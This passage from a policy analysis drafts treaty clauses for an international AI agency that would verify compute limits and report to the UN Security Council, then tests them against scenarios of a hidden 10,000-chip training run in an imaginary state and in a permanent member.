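> 5. *Warnings.* The Director General shall warn the board, the UN Secretary-General and every Security Council member within 24 hours of learning of the theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control over a model, or AI assistance with weapons of mass destruction. The Director General may also warn them of any other urgent danger. A warning shall not accuse a party of noncompliance.
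>
> 6. *Interim measures.* When the Director General certifies that a party holds undeclared chips or has refused an inspection, that party shall stop training at the site and preserve its records, and other parties shall stop supplying it with AI chips. If the accused is a permanent member of the Security Council, any other permanent member may close one site of similar size to inspectors. These measures end when inspectors gain access or account for the chips. They lapse after 90 days unless the Director General certifies the facts again.
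>
> 7. *Secret evidence.* The agency shall keep secret evidence on its premises. The accused and each Security Council member may send one expert, bound to secrecy, to examine the records needed to test the report. The agency shall not show anyone a working cyberattack until the software's maker has fixed the flaw.

The relationship agreement with the UN would need these lines:

> A. The Secretary-General shall circulate the agency's reports and warnings to all Security Council members within 24 hours, and shall send its reports to the General Assembly.
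>
> B. The United Nations shall protect the agency's secret evidence and examine it only on the agency's premises.
>
> C. The Director General may accept an invitation to address the Council by video.
>
> D. The agency shall decide within 48 hours how to act on a Council resolution, and shall inform the Council of its decision.

The treaty and the agreement would both contain the rules on requests from the Council:

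> E. The agency shall inspect a site in a non-member state if a Chapter VII resolution obliges that state to admit inspectors and specifies what they are to check. The board may postpone the inspection if the agency's emergency reserve cannot cover the cost.
>
> F. The Director General shall report any refusal to the Council and all parties within 48 hours.
>
> G. The agency shall pause an inspection only if a Chapter VII resolution names one site and a reason. The pause ends after 30 days. Seals, cameras and chip records shall stay in operation throughout.

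### The choices and their alternatives

The simplest alternative to the three triggers is the IAEA Statute's single trigger, noncompliance, but the IAEA Board has avoided reporting cases by not using that word. The threshold of 1,000 chips keeps minor cases away from the Council without relying on the Chemical Weapons Convention's undefined phrase "particular gravity". A thousand H100s would take about a month to reach the treaty's limit, so the agency would have some time to find them.

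Baker and colleagues note that an agency could presume a state guilty of the suspected violation if it will not cooperate. Article X instead makes refusal a ground for referral in itself, because a state might refuse in order to protect an unrelated military secret in the building. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) suggests having an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve searches. That would protect states from harassment, but the host could delay searches by withholding its consent. Scher also points out that no state has ever used the right to short-notice challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The AI agency's staff should therefore be able to start an inspection without waiting for a government to request one.

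The third trigger, inability to verify, adapts paragraph 19 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, replacing "may" with "shall". It carries no interim measures because the state may not be at fault, for example if someone has bombed the site. During the five days, the staff could take the first steps Baker and colleagues recommend for ambiguous evidence: asking for clarification, investigating the suspicious site, and then using more intrusive checks.

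"Reasonable grounds" is the standard that OPCW investigators used in Syria. A treaty could instead set a number, such as the 90 per cent confidence that Baker and colleagues mention as a level an agency might accept. This would be less precise than it sounds, because the probability that a particular state has cheated depends on how often states cheat as well as on how well a power meter performs in a simulation. Requiring a second kind of evidence, such as shipping records, is a more practical protection against false alarms.

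The Chemical Weapons Convention's two-thirds rule would let abstaining governments protect the accused, so Article X requires only a majority of those voting. It also bars the accused from voting, because a vote would encourage it to trade that vote for help in other cases. Letting the accused vote might make the treaty easier for governments to accept, and one vote in thirty-five would rarely change the result. The exclusion could not work in the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, since the only remaining voter would be the accused's main rival.

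Sending the report by default gives the board less to bargain with than the IAEA Board had over Iran in 2003. The single seven-day delay leaves little time for a deal, but 10,000 H100s could finish two forbidden runs in that week. The IAEA Board instead has to approve every report by vote, which let it take fifteen months to report its June 2025 finding against Iran.

Under paragraph 5, the Director General can alert the Council before the staff know whether any state is responsible. Letting only the board issue warnings would reduce false alarms but could delay a warning by days after a theft. The main alternative to interim measures is to wait for the Council to act, which would let the accused keep importing chips during the debate.

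Drafters could handle secret evidence by copying the IAEA's duty to give the Council whatever it requires, but that would expose companies' models to their foreign rivals. At the other extreme, Baker and colleagues describe tests whose only output is yes or no. These protect secrets best but would give a sceptical government nothing to examine. As a compromise, Article X admits one expert from each government concerned.

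Line G binds only the agency, not the Council.

### Ten thousand chips in Arvenia

Arvenia is an imaginary party to the treaty and has no veto. A foreign broker has bought 10,000 H100s that inspectors cannot find. Satellite pictures show new cooling towers beside a small Arvenian warehouse, but no sales record links the chips to the warehouse. The staff therefore have only one kind of evidence and cannot use trigger 1(a). Suppose training begins on the day the agency asks to inspect the warehouse. The last column assumes the chips run at 40 per cent of their capacity.

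| Day | What happens | Computation so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agency asks to inspect and Arvenia refuses | None |
| 1 | The Director General certifies the refusal, reports it to all parties and warns the Council's members; suppliers stop chip deliveries | 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3 | The hidden run passes the treaty's limit | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 4 | The board finds noncompliance, and the report goes to New York | 1.4 × 10^24 |
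| 5 | The Secretary-General circulates the report, and a Council member requests a meeting | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | The Council meets and the Director General briefs it by video | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 10 | The Council orders Arvenia to admit inspectors | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 12 | Inspectors enter, count the chips and seal them | 4.1 × 10^24 |

The Council's members would hear of the danger two days before the run passed the limit, but the Council would not order an inspection until a week after the run had passed it. Even this timetable is optimistic, since it allows six days from referral to resolution, and North Korea's case took forty in 1993. At that pace the order would come on day 44, after about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The same chips would need 292 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so the referral could still stop a much larger run.

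Arvenia might erase its logs and copy the model before it let the inspectors in. They could then prove that Arvenia had held 10,000 undeclared chips, but perhaps not what it had trained on them or who had used them. Epoch AI warns, in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal its users. Arvenia's government would still be responsible for refusing the inspection, whoever owned the warehouse.

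The evidence of the refusal would also contain no secrets, so the agency could publish the inspectors' record and the satellite pictures without exposing any code.

If the broker's government had reported the sale, the agency might have traced the chips before anyone installed them.

### The same warehouse in a permanent member

Now suppose that the warehouse is in the United States or China.

| Step | Result |
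|---|---|
| Certifying the refusal and warning the Council's members | Works as before |
| Stopping chip deliveries | Weak: the United States designs many of the best chips, and China has been building its own supply |
| Closing a similar site in a rival country | Works, but inspectors lose access to two sites |
| Finding noncompliance | Possible, though the accused's allies may oppose it or abstain |
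| Sending the report to New York | Works, even if the board makes no finding |
| Holding a Council meeting | Works if nine members agree |
| Ordering an inspection or imposing sanctions | Stops at the accused's veto |
| Debating the case in the General Assembly | Works, but the Assembly can only recommend measures |

The first six days could look much the same as in Arvenia, but on day 10 the accused government would veto the order to admit inspectors. The chips would keep running, and the other governments would have to decide what to do with a report they could not enforce.

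The accused's main rival would at least know the size of the suspected cluster and how certain the staff were, which might persuade it to close one site to inspectors instead of leaving the treaty. But the rival would also have to consider whether the accused had other hidden sites, which the report could not rule out.

A large power also has less reason to hide chips in a warehouse, because it could cheat inside a declared data centre, where 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. If it locked the inspectors out, the run would finish long before the 24-hour trigger took effect. The agency would have to rely on meters and cameras already in place, and the state could dispute a power reading much more easily than a refusal to admit inspectors.
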